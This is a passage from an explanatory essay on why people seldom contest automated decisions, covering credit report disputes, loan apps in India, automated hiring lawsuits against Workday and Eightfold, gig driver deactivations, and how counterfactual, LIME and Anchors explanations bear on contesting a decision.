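For the 2012 study, researchers went through 2,968 credit reports with the 1,001 people they described. A study associate helped each person look for mistakes and encouraged them to dispute any that might affect their score. Of these people, 262, or 26%, disputed something. The bureaus changed at least one report for 206 of them, and 129 saw their score change. For 52 people, about one in 20, the score rose enough to put them in a better risk band for car loans. According to the FTC, only about one person in 250 had a score change by more than 100 points.

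The study is unusual in this field because its disputes and corrections were real. Of the 262 people, 97 had all their disputes dealt with, 109 had only some dealt with, and 56 got no change. Corrections are an imperfect measure of error, because a bureau may delete a true record that the lender fails to verify, or keep a false one that the lender insists on. Participants also mostly disputed items that hurt them, so the study can't show how many reports are wrong in the borrower's favor. Only 3.9% of the people invited took part, although they resembled the others in most of the ways that might affect a score.

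More importantly for Ruth, the study shows how many errors people dispute when a trained person goes through the report with them. Many participants would presumably have found fewer alone.

Even with this help, some people planned to give up. The FTC later surveyed 121 participants whose disputes the bureaus hadn't fully resolved. By then 37 had accepted that the disputed information was right. The other 84 still thought at least some of it was wrong, and half of those said they planned to drop the matter. They had already noticed a mistake, blamed somebody and made a claim, so they meant to stop at the last step, which was persisting.

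In *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports*, Sandler (2021) examined how often people dispute accounts without a study associate. He searched a CFPB sample of about five million credit records from one bureau for the flag that appears when someone disputes an account. Among accounts opened between 2012 and 2019, 2.1% of general credit cards had been flagged at least once, compared with under 1% of car loans, student loans and store cards.

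Most errors may well go undisputed, but comparing these figures with the 26% can't establish that. Sandler counted accounts rather than people, at one bureau instead of three, and his quarterly data missed disputes that ended quickly. He also left out debts in collection, almost 5% of which had a dispute.

On average, an account had been on file for more than two years before a flag appeared. This delay could be because people check their reports only when something goes wrong. But some of the errors may have arisen late in that period, so people may not have lived with false records for the full two years.

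Sandler also found that disputes were more common among people with low scores. For car loans, student loans and store cards, borrowers who disputed were roughly twice as likely as those who didn't to have a score below 620. In mostly Black neighborhoods, 2.8% of car loans had a dispute flag, compared with 0.8% in mostly white ones. This gap shrank but didn't disappear when Sandler adjusted for age, credit score and local income.

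Perhaps these borrowers' reports contain more mistakes. Or perhaps lenders refuse them more often, so they get more adverse action notices and have more reasons to check their reports. In that case, the notices are partly working as intended. Under either explanation, people with poor credit don't necessarily accept what their files contain.

People can also complain to the CFPB, and they increasingly do. Lux and colleagues report that credit reporting made up 46% of complaints to the regulator in 2016 and over 90% in 2024. The most common subject was inaccurate information. In 2021 the three bureaus reported giving relief in fewer than 2% of the complaints the CFPB examined, down from nearly 25% in 2019. We don't know how many of the complaints were justified, but someone who concluded in 2021 that complaining was useless had some grounds for it.

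### Seventy-two mothers and their scores

Collins, Halpern-Meekin and colleagues (2023), in *If I don't have credit, I don't have anything*, examined whether people excluded by credit scoring see it as legitimate. They drew on up to four rounds of interviews with 72 mothers in Louisiana and Minnesota, all of whom had low incomes at recruitment. Of the mothers, 64% were Black and 10% were Hispanic. They were taking part in a trial of monthly cash gifts and had not been chosen for an interest in credit, but nearly half brought up credit scores before the interviewers did.

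Fifty of the 72 said they knew their score. Collins and colleagues also analysed a national survey in which 90% of 866 low-income mothers rated their own credit record rather than answering "don't know". The researchers didn't check any of these answers against actual scores.

The mothers often had a good idea of what raises a credit score: paying on time, clearing debts, and using a card sparingly. One, Camille, bought a television from a rent-to-own shop to build a credit record, and would have let her phone get cut off rather than miss a payment on the television. But their knowledge had gaps. They spoke of the bureaus and the various scores as one system, and some closed accounts to avoid debt they couldn't repay, which was prudent but can lower a score.

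When lenders refused them, the mothers generally didn't reject credit scoring. Houa was angry with her bank, which wouldn't lend her $2,000. Dominique thought "they check credit too much these days", but resolved to improve her own credit. Collins and colleagues conclude that the mothers accepted the system as legitimate.

That may be too strong. The interviewers asked how a credit score affected what the mothers could do, and the evidence that the mothers accepted the system is largely that none of them condemned it in reply. Someone who thinks scoring is unfair but permanent might well talk about how to raise her score, because she can do something about that. Heather, who was trying to get through each day with her daughter, called credit "background noise".

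The mothers' folk theory is roughly that a credit score reflects how you have handled money. This is mostly true, which could lead people to overlook errors. Stephanie had a score of 700 until a bill went to a debt collector. Her score dropped by about 55 points, she no longer qualified for a small business loan, and she said she would build the score up again. Nothing suggests that the bill was a mistake. But participants in the FTC's 2012 study disputed 502 items about debts in collection, and the bureaus changed 267 of them, so a bill like Stephanie's is worth checking. A person who assumes that she caused a fall in her score may seek recourse by paying her bills more carefully, and leave a false debt in her file that she had grounds to contest.

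This is an inference, since none of these studies tested whether people who see their score as a record of their own conduct search less for errors. There is also evidence against it. The mothers mentioned disputing incorrect information as one of their strategies, and people with low scores dispute more, according to Sandler's figures. Knowing how scoring works could even help, because someone who knows how much a late payment lowers a score has a reason to check for one reported by mistake. Researchers could test the idea by asking people what determines a score and then seeing who spots an error planted in a sample report.

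### Emailing 400,000 borrowers about their scores

The best evidence on what people do when they see their score comes from a randomised experiment. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019, *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*) worked with Sallie Mae, a student lender that put its customers' FICO scores on its website in June 2015. All 406,994 borrowers in the study could view their scores there, and about 90% of them, chosen at random, also got an email every three months to tell them the score was available. The web page showed the score with two reasons for it, such as the number of overdue accounts.

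The emails raised the share of people who looked at their score during the first year by about eight percentage points. At the end of that year, 17.5% of borrowers who got no emails had a payment at least 30 days overdue, and the emails reduced this by 0.7 percentage points. They also raised the average score by two-thirds of a point. These effects are small, which is unsurprising because more than half of the recipients never opened an email. Homonoff and colleagues estimate that people who looked because of the emails gained about eight points on their score, assuming that the emails worked only by getting people to look. The effect on late payments had faded by the end of the second year, but the effect on scores largely lasted.

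Among the 3,511 borrowers who answered a survey, those who got the emails were more likely to know roughly what their score was and less likely to overestimate it. They were no better at telling good credit habits from bad ones, because nearly everyone could already do that. The emails improved borrowers' knowledge of their own scores, which suggests that a lesson on how scoring works would have achieved less.

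The experiment measured behavior but didn't count disputes. Most of the improvement was probably recourse, with people paying on time to raise their scores. Some could have come from corrections, because the researchers took late payments from credit files. If a borrower saw a reason that made no sense, found a false late payment and had the bureau remove it, she would appear in the data to be paying more reliably. But payments also improved among people whose page hadn't mentioned overdue accounts, so corrections can't be the whole explanation.

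A score page like this one therefore only partly helps someone with an error in her file. It draws her attention to the score, and one of the reasons listed may surprise her. But "too many overdue accounts" reads like advice to pay on time, and she has to work out for herself that the statement might be false.

### Gratitude to a loan app

The American mothers were trying to gain access to the credit system, whereas in India, apps that lend small sums within minutes accepted many people whom banks had turned away. Ramesh, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability*, interviewed 29 users of these apps, mainly from Karnataka and Tamil Nadu, who had all lost income during the pandemic. Loans started at around 500 rupees (about $7). To decide whom to lend to, the apps' software uses credit scores and data from the applicant's phone, which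 can include location, text messages about money and the model of the device.

The alternatives to the apps explain much of how the borrowers felt. Banks required documents the borrowers didn't have, moneylenders harassed them, and relatives lectured them. One woman who asked her family for help with school fees was told to send her child to a free government school. An app needed a few details and a selfie, and one borrower had her money within five minutes. Another called his app "a friend in need" and defended its high fees, saying the company had salaries to pay. Companies often deducted 20% to 25% of a loan in charges before paying it out, then charged 15% to 35% interest.

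Many borrowers felt that, besides repaying the money, they had to accept whatever terms came with the loan, and they clicked "agree" without reading them. They gave the apps access to their contacts and photos, which some saw as proof of their honesty. One woman compared it to leaving gold with a pawnbroker: "in the same way digitally we have to pledge all our information".

Some lenders used that information against borrowers. When one man fell behind on his repayments, the lender sent his photo and details of his debt to his friends and family. He lost friends and his job, and attempted suicide. The people interviewed knew that such things happened, but very few criticised the apps. One borrower who had suffered similar abuse concluded that they should have thought harder about repaying before taking the loan.

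Borrowers had theories about how the apps chose whom to lend to. One woman guessed that men got bigger loans because they earned more and had credit cards, so she applied on her husband's phone and advised a friend to do the same. Another borrower, who had dark skin, praised the app for ignoring caste, religion and skin color and said "we cannot find fault with the app", but also talked about lightening their face in a photo to get past the software. Both borrowers suspected unequal treatment and looked for a way around it, but didn't treat it as grounds for a complaint.

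The case closest to Ruth's is that of a woman whom an app refused a loan without explanation, though she was sure she qualified. "Maybe I made some mistake while typing," she said. She may have been right, and Ruth needs to suspect a typing error too. But Ruth's missing zero was the bank's mistake, whereas this woman thought the mistake might be her own, so she had nobody else to blame. Ramesh and colleagues found that refusals and other bad experiences made people ashamed and less likely to ask for help. Another borrower felt that a gate had closed and gave up on such apps altogether.

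These findings are based on what people reported about their feelings and past behavior, and the study didn't count complaints or refunds. Several participants were delighted to take part because they wanted to thank the loan companies, so the sample may be more grateful than borrowers in general. The main interviewer's name and dialect also revealed a more privileged caste and class, which may have affected what people were willing to say.

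### Trust in AI, and the rules since

Some of the borrowers' deference may have been to AI rather than to lenders. A 2022 paper by Kapania, Siy and colleagues, whose title begins "Because AI is 100% right and safe", found that users in India often treat AI's judgments as correct and safe whatever is at stake, according to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026). People interviewed for *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021) also described high trust in automation, and said that AI gained authority from seeming neutral and free of human involvement. Nithya Sambasivan worked on both the Kapania and Ramesh papers, so they are not entirely independent.

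A borrower who thinks the software can't be wrong will take a refusal to mean that something is wrong with her or with what she typed. Gratitude explains this self-blame less well, since the woman who blamed her typing hadn't received a loan.

The Reserve Bank of India, which regulates lenders, had paid little attention to loan apps before December 2020. In September 2022 it issued guidelines that barred regulated lenders' apps from reading borrowers' contact lists and call logs, and required those lenders to appoint someone to handle complaints. Restricting access to contacts makes it harder to shame borrowers in front of their friends, but the complaints officer helps only borrowers who think they have something to complain about.

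### Why the decision goes unchallenged

An American mother who blames herself for a low score and an Indian borrower who feels indebted to an app may both fail to contest a wrong decision, but they would probably need different kinds of help. The mother already checks her score and wants it to rise. Learning that one in five participants in the FTC's study got a report changed would give her a good reason to read her own, and disputing an error would fit with her efforts to raise her score. The same statistic might do little to encourage a borrower who thinks it would be ungrateful to find fault with the app.

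Borrowers may also express gratitude partly out of caution. Some apps offered 500 rupees first and 1,000 once the borrower had repaid, so a borrower who quarrelled with the lender risked losing the next loan. Ramesh and colleagues stress this dependence and doubt that more information would overcome it. If they are right, these borrowers might benefit more from a second lender offering the same loan than from an explanation of the software.

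Americans have an advantage because they can take a dispute to the credit bureau without confronting the lender they hope to borrow from. This doesn't help with a mistake in the lender's own records, so Ruth would still have to argue with her bank.

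## Rejected job applicants and deactivated drivers

The bank at least sent Ruth a message saying it had refused her, but many job applicants never hear anything. They often conclude that software rejected their resume before anyone read it, and this has become one of the best-known folk theories about automated decisions.

### The belief that nobody reads the resume

An applicant tracking system is software that employers use to collect applications, sort them and send replies. According to a popular claim, these systems reject 75% of resumes before a person sees them. The claim dates to at least 2012, when CIO magazine attributed a version of it to Preptel, a company that sold help getting resumes past the software. Nobody seems to have found a study as the source of the number.

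Companies that sell resume help still supply much of the evidence, and they contradict each other. A contributor's article on GeekWire describes a survey by one of them, Enhancv, in which 92% of recruiters said their system didn't automatically reject resumes for formatting, content or design. The other 8% used automatic rejection only for things like a missing license or a very low match score. The percentages in the article are all multiples of four, as they would be if Enhancv had surveyed 25 people.

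MyPerfectResume, another resume company, found that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions. Half said their tools automatically reject "up to 50%" of applications before any human review, according to Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. An employer whose software rejects 2% of applications could truthfully give the same answer.

A better survey is *Hidden Workers* (Fuller et al., 2021), for which Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture questioned more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. Of these, 88% thought their companies' screening excluded qualified candidates for highly skilled jobs because they didn't match the exact criteria. About half of the companies filtered out people who had been out of work for more than six months. These figures don't show how many applications software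 rejects on its own.

The most detailed account of how the software works comes from a lawsuit against Workday, whose recruiting software thousands of employers use. In a court filing, Workday (2025) explained that an employer can have the software automatically reject anyone who says they won't relocate, and can send the rejection email immediately or later. Employers can also reject applicants in bulk, or look only at applicants somebody has recommended. An application can therefore go unread without any AI having judged it. Workday said that its AI never decides whom to reject, but as the defendant it had an interest in saying so.

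Workday also told the court that 1.1 billion applications "were rejected" using its software during the period at issue, as quoted in Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). That figure would include people whom a recruiter considered carefully and turned down, so it is not a count of rejections by AI. Most applications fail however the employer reads them. In 2024, employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications and made about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications, according to the plaintiffs' figures, reported in Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

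The belief is therefore partly right. Employers can choose to reject applicants automatically, but there is no reliable figure for how often they do.

A partly correct theory can still mislead people about what to fix. Suppose Omar, a cook, applies for a job in another city and accidentally ticks the box saying he won't move. He is rejected within a minute and correctly concludes that nobody read his resume. If he also thinks the software rejected him for his wording, he will spend the evening adding keywords to his resume, which was fine, instead of correcting his answer about moving.

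### How computing students respond

*Navigating Automated Hiring* (Armstrong and Metaxa, 2025) surveyed 448 computing students at three universities in Philadelphia. The students read 15 short descriptions of a hiring process, covering a coding test, a resume review and an interview. In each, either people made the decision alone, an algorithm made it alone, or people checked some or all of the algorithm's decisions. The students rated from 1 to 5 how fair each process seemed and whether they would want to go through it.

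Ratings fell as the algorithm's role grew, and were always lowest when it worked alone. Students minded the algorithm least for coding tests and most for interviews, a pattern similar to the distinction participants in the blame experiments drew between mechanical and human skills. When people checked only some of the algorithm's decisions, students rated checking the rejections about half a point fairer than checking the acceptances. One student wrote that wrongly rejecting a deserving applicant is a lot worse than letting an undeserving one through.

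The survey covered what students had done as well as their attitudes. Of the students, 69% said they had practised for coding tests, 42% had added keywords from the job description to their resume, and 26% had run their resume through a scanner to see how software would read it. Half had applied to more than 20 companies, and one had applied to 600. More than half (57%) had been recommended by somebody at a company at least once.

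Armstrong and Metaxa also found that job offers were more common among students with higher family incomes and among those who had referrals for a larger share of their applications. Adding keywords, scanning resumes, practising for tests and applying widely made no significant difference.

This doesn't prove that keywords are useless. Many students didn't give their family income, which the analysis needed, so it could have missed a small benefit. Struggling students may also have been more likely to rewrite their resumes, which would hide any benefit from doing so. The survey also took place in the autumn, before some students had received their offers.

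Still, the result fits what Workday said about employers who read only recommended applicants' resumes. Keywords can't help anyone else at such a company, because nobody opens their resumes. Students who used referrals also rated automated hiring as less fair. Armstrong and Metaxa suggest that these students had seen how easily connections let someone bypass it.

Family income could matter for many reasons, including unpaid internships that poorer students can't afford. One student got a job after their father supplied a code for applying and a meeting followed. Earlier interviews by Chua and colleagues, which Armstrong and Metaxa cite, suggest another reason. Students from all backgrounds knew that connections helped, but upper-middle-class students were more comfortable emailing strangers at a company. Others asked only people they were close to.

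Armstrong had heard about many of these strategies in interviews with computing students, published with Everson and Ko in 2023 as *Navigating a Black Box*. Some of the students had been through automated screening without knowing it. The students thought a recruiter could see skills that software would miss, and they wanted the recognition of having a person look at their work. But they responded by getting referrals, editing their resumes and practising for tests, which are all forms of recourse.

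None of the 13 strategies that Armstrong and Metaxa list involves asking an employer to reconsider. The researchers may not have asked the students about this, so we can't conclude that nobody tried it.

### Why applicants move on

Applicants have good reasons to move on. In the Philadelphia survey, 83% said they had received no feedback during the hiring process, and 77% didn't know how employers had used their data. An applicant in this position can't tell whether she lost out to a better candidate, failed an automatic filter or applied after the employer had stopped reading applications. Only the filter involves an automated decision, and that decision may have been correct.

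If Omar suspects a mistake, he has nowhere obvious to complain. Employers in the United States don't generally let rejected applicants appeal, and they have little reason to start. Armstrong and Metaxa point out that employers would rather miss a qualified applicant than advance an unqualified one, whereas applicants want the opposite. A restaurant with 200 applications for one job may still find a good cook after wrongly rejecting Omar.

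Omar can also apply to other restaurants, and he could use the time he would spend arguing with one that has probably filled the job to write another application. By contrast, someone who loses Universal Credit can't claim it from a different government. So adapting is often sensible for applicants, even when they know the software was wrong. But if everyone rejected by a faulty filter moves on, the employer may never learn about the fault.

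This makes it hard to blame folk theories for the lack of complaints. An applicant who understood the software perfectly would still have no stated reasons to dispute and no one to appeal to. An applicant's theory matters more for what he does next, since Omar could have corrected his answer about relocation if he had suspected that it was the problem.

### Mobley and 15,000 others against Workday

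A few applicants have gone to court. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and every employer had rejected him. He alleges an error in the rule, arguing that the AI disadvantages older, Black and disabled applicants. Workday denies this.

Mobley couldn't see inside the software, so he relied on the sort of evidence people base folk theories on. Some rejections came within hours, or early in the morning when an office would be empty. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of the case proceed, citing the number of rejections and the timing of the emails as reasons the software might plausibly be responsible. An informal theory thus helped Mobley get past the first stage of the case, when he had to make a plausible allegation but not yet prove it.

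The timing of a rejection email is weak evidence of how the decision was made, however. Omar's one-minute rejection came from a rule about relocation, with no AI involved. An employer can also delay an automatic email, so a slow reply doesn't show that somebody read the application.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Mobley had met a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have since joined. This is one of the few figures for rejected applicants that counts actions rather than attitudes or intentions. But they joined a lawsuit someone else had started, after the court had arranged for applicants to be notified, so the figure doesn't show that 15,000 people would have complained on their own.

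The people who sued had also been adapting. Mobley sometimes left the dates of his education off his resume to hide his age from employers, and Jill Hughes, who joined the case early, always left out such dates when she could. Another early participant, Sheilah Johnson-Rocha, estimated that she had applied for about 2,000 jobs since March 2023. Workday stressed that several of them admitted applying for jobs they weren't qualified for, which could explain some of the rejections without discrimination.

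In the same filing, Workday argued that the court shouldn't notify other applicants, partly because they couldn't tell whether its software had denied them a recommendation. This may well be true, but it means a company can use applicants' ignorance in court against those who complain, and that ignorance already keeps many others from complaining.

Workday made a similar argument on 10 November 2026, when it asked Judge Lin to break up the group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It said that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there was no evidence that its AI had scored or screened them. The plaintiffs had described applying to 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed AI features and nearly 500 that hadn't. Workday said they reported the same outcomes from both, either rejection or silence.

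If that is right, applicants can't tell from their own experience whether AI was involved. The AI could still discriminate by lowering older applicants' chances without changing what a rejection looks like. The plaintiffs' expert hadn't analysed age because the data the plaintiffs obtained in the case didn't include it.

The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. Sellers reports that in June 2026 Judge Lin refused to dismiss most of the remaining claims, including one that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability. In September the plaintiffs asked to bring the race, sex, age and disability claims as a class action, which could cover millions of people. A hearing on that request and on Workday's motion to break up the age group is set for 9 March 2027.

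### A credit law for job applicants

Eric Kistler and other applicants are suing Eightfold AI, which assesses candidates for large employers, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). They allege that Eightfold compiled data on them and predicted how well they would fit a job, with labels such as "team player" and "introvert", before any human looked at their applications, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Eightfold has denied scraping social media, according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*.

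The plaintiffs argue that these assessments are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law that lets Americans see and dispute their credit reports. They complain that applicants could not correct inaccuracies (Bloomberg Government, *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026). Kistler told The New York Times that "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issue" (quoted in LegalReader, *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for “Gatekeeping” Resumes*, 2026).

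Mobley has to show that the software harms a group of people, whereas Kistler is asking to see what a company recorded about an individual applicant. Kistler's approach would help more with data errors but less with a biased rule applied to accurate data. For example, an applicant whose file listed the wrong degree could correct it without proving discrimination or understanding how Eightfold calculates a score.

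In April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it supplies software for employers' internal use and isn't a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In October, this suit and Mobley's were still testing how far existing law applies to hiring software (Mills, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, 2026).

### Two complaints in New York City

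Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. Employers can face fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

The notice should make more applicants aware that an algorithm is involved. However, employers have considerable discretion over whether the law covers their tool, and applicants may struggle to find the audits that employers do publish. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audits and 13 notices. Some of the other employers may not have used a tool that the law covers, but outsiders can't tell which ones.

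In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforces the law. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. It had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. When the auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, three-quarters of their calls didn't reach the right department.

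The city was relying on applicants to report violations that were almost invisible to them. To make a valid complaint, someone would have to know about the law, suspect that an employer used a covered tool, and notice that a document was missing from its website. More applicants must have had grounds to complain than the two complaints in two years suggest.

Even full compliance wouldn't have helped Omar much. The required audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races, but don't show whether it made a mistake about a particular person. The law also gives him no right to have his rejection reviewed.

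### Drivers compare notes

A driver or courier who works through an app finds out quickly when the company deactivates her account, because she can't log in and her income from the app stops. She knows which company is responsible, and she has usually worked with its software for months, so she has had many chances to form theories about it, much as Facebook users have with their feed.

Lee, who ran the workplace fairness experiment, and other colleagues had earlier interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers for *Working with Machines* (2015). Many of the drivers had worked out that the software tended to offer rides to nearby cars. One driver wanted a break but had to stay logged in to earn an hourly bonus, so he parked among other drivers' cars, where he was less likely to get a request. His theory was good enough to get him a rest, but he was using the system rather than contesting it.

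Drivers also shared what they learned. In *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016), Rosenblat and Stark studied online forums for Uber drivers and interviewed seven drivers. Forum members compared their pay, their ratings and the company's messages, and argued over how the software worked. Drivers who emailed Uber for help often got template replies, so other drivers could be more informative than the company. Forums can also spread false theories. Neither study measured how many drivers appealed a deactivation or how many won.

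Job applicants also share their experiences on forums. *Developing a Fair Online Recruitment Framework Based on Job-seekers' Fairness Concerns* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2025) drew on 216,441 posts from r/jobs, a Reddit forum that had 1.6 million members by August 2024. Applicants' concerns included discrimination, employers misreading their qualifications, and the imbalance of power between employers and applicants. But people on r/jobs have applied to different employers for different jobs, and may not know what software those employers used, so their posts are much weaker evidence of a common cause than a hundred Uber drivers' descriptions of the same message.

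### Appealing against a deactivation

Deactivation seems to be common, although the figures come from groups that campaign against it. The Asian Law Caucus and Rideshare Drivers United surveyed 810 California drivers for *Fired by an App* (2023), and about two-thirds said that a company had deactivated them temporarily or permanently. Drivers who have had trouble with an app are more likely to hear from such groups and answer their surveys, so the true share may well be lower. The figure also includes justified deactivations, such as those of dangerous drivers.

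Some deactivated workers are certain that the company is wrong. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in Britain, had to take selfies so the app could check his identity. In 2021 Uber told him that his photos had repeatedly failed to match and removed him from the app. Manjang knew that he was the person in the photos, much as people in Michigan knew that they hadn't meant to defraud anyone. He asked for a person to review the decision, but Uber initially stood by it.

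Manjang took Uber to an employment tribunal with funding from Britain's equality watchdog and a drivers' union. Uber settled in 2024, by which time he was working for Uber Eats again. Uber denied that he had lost access because of automated face checks, and the tribunal never ruled on this because the case settled. He got his work back, but he had needed money and legal support that most couriers don't have.

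Other drivers went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its international headquarters. Uber and the ride-hailing company Ola had accused some of them of fraud. They brought their cases under European data protection law, with support from Worker Info Exchange, a British non-profit that helps workers get their data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with the drivers. Uber had argued that its staff reviewed suspected fraud before deactivating anyone, but the court found the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic.

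The court ordered the companies to tell drivers more about how their software had reached decisions about them. It rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding this information. This helped drivers who had been accused of fraud without being told what they had supposedly done, although an explanation doesn't by itself reopen an account. In October 2023 another Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for not fully complying.

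These drivers had noticed the decision, blamed the company and asked it to reconsider. Their main obstacle was that they couldn't find out enough to answer the accusation. A more accurate folk theory about fraud detection in general would have helped little, because each driver needed to know which of their trips had looked suspicious and why.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses several of these problems. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the company must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. Workers can discuss the decision with a contact person, and they or their representative can ask for a review. The company then has two weeks to give a precise written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the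 company must correct it promptly or, if it can't, pay compensation.

Under these rules, a courier in Manjang's position would no longer need a lawsuit to learn the company's reasons. But Uber already said humans were involved in its deactivations, and only after years of litigation did a court find that the humans' role was largely symbolic. A courier who receives a letter signed by a person still can't tell whether that person looked at her photos.

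## Which explanations help a person find an error

The reasons given for a refusal help an applicant correct a mistake only if they let her see the mistake. Computer scientists have developed many ways to explain a model's decisions, but mostly to help people get a better result next time.

Suppose Daniel, who earns £4,200 a month, applies for a loan. Somebody at the bank swaps two digits and records his income as £2,400. The bank lends to anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 0.70. Its model estimates Daniel's at 0.62, so the bank turns him down. With his true income, the estimate would have been 0.78, and he would have got the loan.

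The bank could truthfully tell Daniel, "We would have approved your loan if you had earned just over £900 more a month." (This assumes that the estimate rises steadily with income and reaches 0.70 at £3,300.) This kind of statement, called a counterfactual explanation, describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Daniel would probably read it as advice and ask his boss for overtime. If the bank instead wrote, "We recorded your monthly income as £2,400", he would see the mistake at once.

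Even slightly different wording could help. "We would have approved your loan if your income had been over £3,300" describes the same change in income, but Daniel knows he already earns more than that.

### Accepting the refusal or disputing it

Daniel would be seeking recourse if he asked for overtime, and contesting the refusal if he pointed out the mistake. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König treat these as counterparts. Recourse is meant to change both the bank's decision and whether the person would repay, while contesting is meant to change only the decision, because the person believes she would have repaid all along.

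The philosophers Alice Huang and Thomas Grote point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that a person needs different information to seek recourse, meaning a better decision next time, than to contest the decision she received. Advice on recourse is useful only if it concerns something she can do, such as another internship before she applies again, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns traits she can't change, such as her race or age. A single explanation will therefore rarely serve both purposes.

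### What makes a decision wrong

To work out which explanations can show that a decision was wrong, Freiesleben and colleagues first define what a right one would be. They distinguish three decisions, which for Daniel's loan are:

- The normatively correct decision is to approve the loan if Daniel would in fact repay it.
- The epistemically correct decision is to approve it if the true chance of repayment, for someone with Daniel's true characteristics, is above 0.70.
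- The actual decision is to approve it if the model's estimate, using the recorded characteristics, is above 0.70.

"Correct" here means correct by the bank's own standards. Someone could still argue that a threshold of 0.70 is too strict.

The first two decisions can differ because nobody can predict repayment perfectly. If people like Daniel have a 78% chance of repaying, the bank is right, by its own standard, to lend to all of them, although 22 in every 100 will default. The second and third can differ because the model is inaccurate or because the record is wrong, as it is in Daniel's case.

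Freiesleben and colleagues derive four levels of contestability from these definitions. At the highest level, the decision is wrong about what the person would actually do. At the second, it is wrong about what her characteristics justify. At the third, which they call "somewhere contestability", the model makes a wrong decision about somebody similar to her, though perhaps not about her. At the lowest, the model's estimate for somebody similar is wrong, but perhaps not by enough to change any decision. For example, an estimate of 0.78 when the truth is 0.74 makes no difference to who gets a loan.

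Only the top two levels give the bank a reason to reverse its decision. Most models are wrong about some people, so showing that this one is wrong about someone similar to Daniel does little to help him contest the decision.

### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanation methods reach only the two lower levels. They tested three methods on a standard set of 1,000 German credit records. For each method, they asked what a person could conclude if the explanation conflicted with her common sense, and they assumed her common sense was right.

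Counterfactual explanations were the first method. One applicant asked for 1,344 and was refused, but the model would have approved a request for 1,382. It's hard to see why asking for slightly more money should make someone a better risk. Applications this similar should usually get the same answer, though a lender can properly refuse a 17-year-old and accept an 18-year-old. If these two should get the same answer, the model is wrong about one of them. But it may be wrong to approve the request for 1,382, in which case the applicant's refusal was right.

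The example is striking partly because the researchers let this model overfit, meaning it learned quirks of its training data. It was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than if it had approved everybody, because 70% of the people in the data were good borrowers.

The second method, LIME, shows roughly how much each factor counts for a particular person. It makes many slightly altered copies of her application, records the model's estimate for each, and fits a simple formula that gives each factor a weight. For the same applicant, LIME gave the size of the loan a positive weight, so asking for more seemed to help. This again suggests that the model is wrong, but its decisions may still be right. Suppose that as income rises across some range, people's true chance of repaying goes up from 50% to 70%, while the model's estimate goes down from 100% to 60%. The model has the effect of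 income backwards, but if the bank lends to anyone above 50%, it still makes the right decision about everybody in that range.

The third method, Anchors, looks for a rule that always or almost always determines the outcome, whatever else changes. A simpler model refused every applicant in its training data who wanted a loan for more than 31 months and had a certain type of current account record. Suppose an applicant believes that people with good savings should get long loans. If she is right, the model must be wrong about some people who fit both its rule and hers, but she may not be one of them.

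The argument about Anchors is weaker than it looks, because the applicant in Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample doesn't meet the conditions of the common-sense rule. If she had good savings, and good savings were enough for approval, her refusal would be wrong, but she could have worked that out from the refusal and her savings, without any Anchor.

All of this assumes that people's common sense is right, and often it isn't. Many people think a very high salary should guarantee a loan, but large debts can outweigh it. Someone with a mistaken idea of what makes a good borrower may think the model has made an error when it hasn't.

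### Three kinds of evidence about the person's own case

Freiesleben and colleagues then describe three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. The simplest is evidence that the bank has a fact wrong. They recommend letting people see the information used in a decision and try different values in the model. Daniel could enter £4,200, see the estimate rise to 0.78 and send in a payslip. The bank could reply that its model is unreliable for people who earn £4,200, but then it would have to explain why it uses the model for them.

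Checking the figures behind a bank's decision is close to how Americans correct a credit report, and it requires no theory of how the software works. But it works only if the bank shows the figures its software actually used. Robodebt recipients could check their employer's total for the year, which was often correct, but not the false fortnightly figures the software derived from it.

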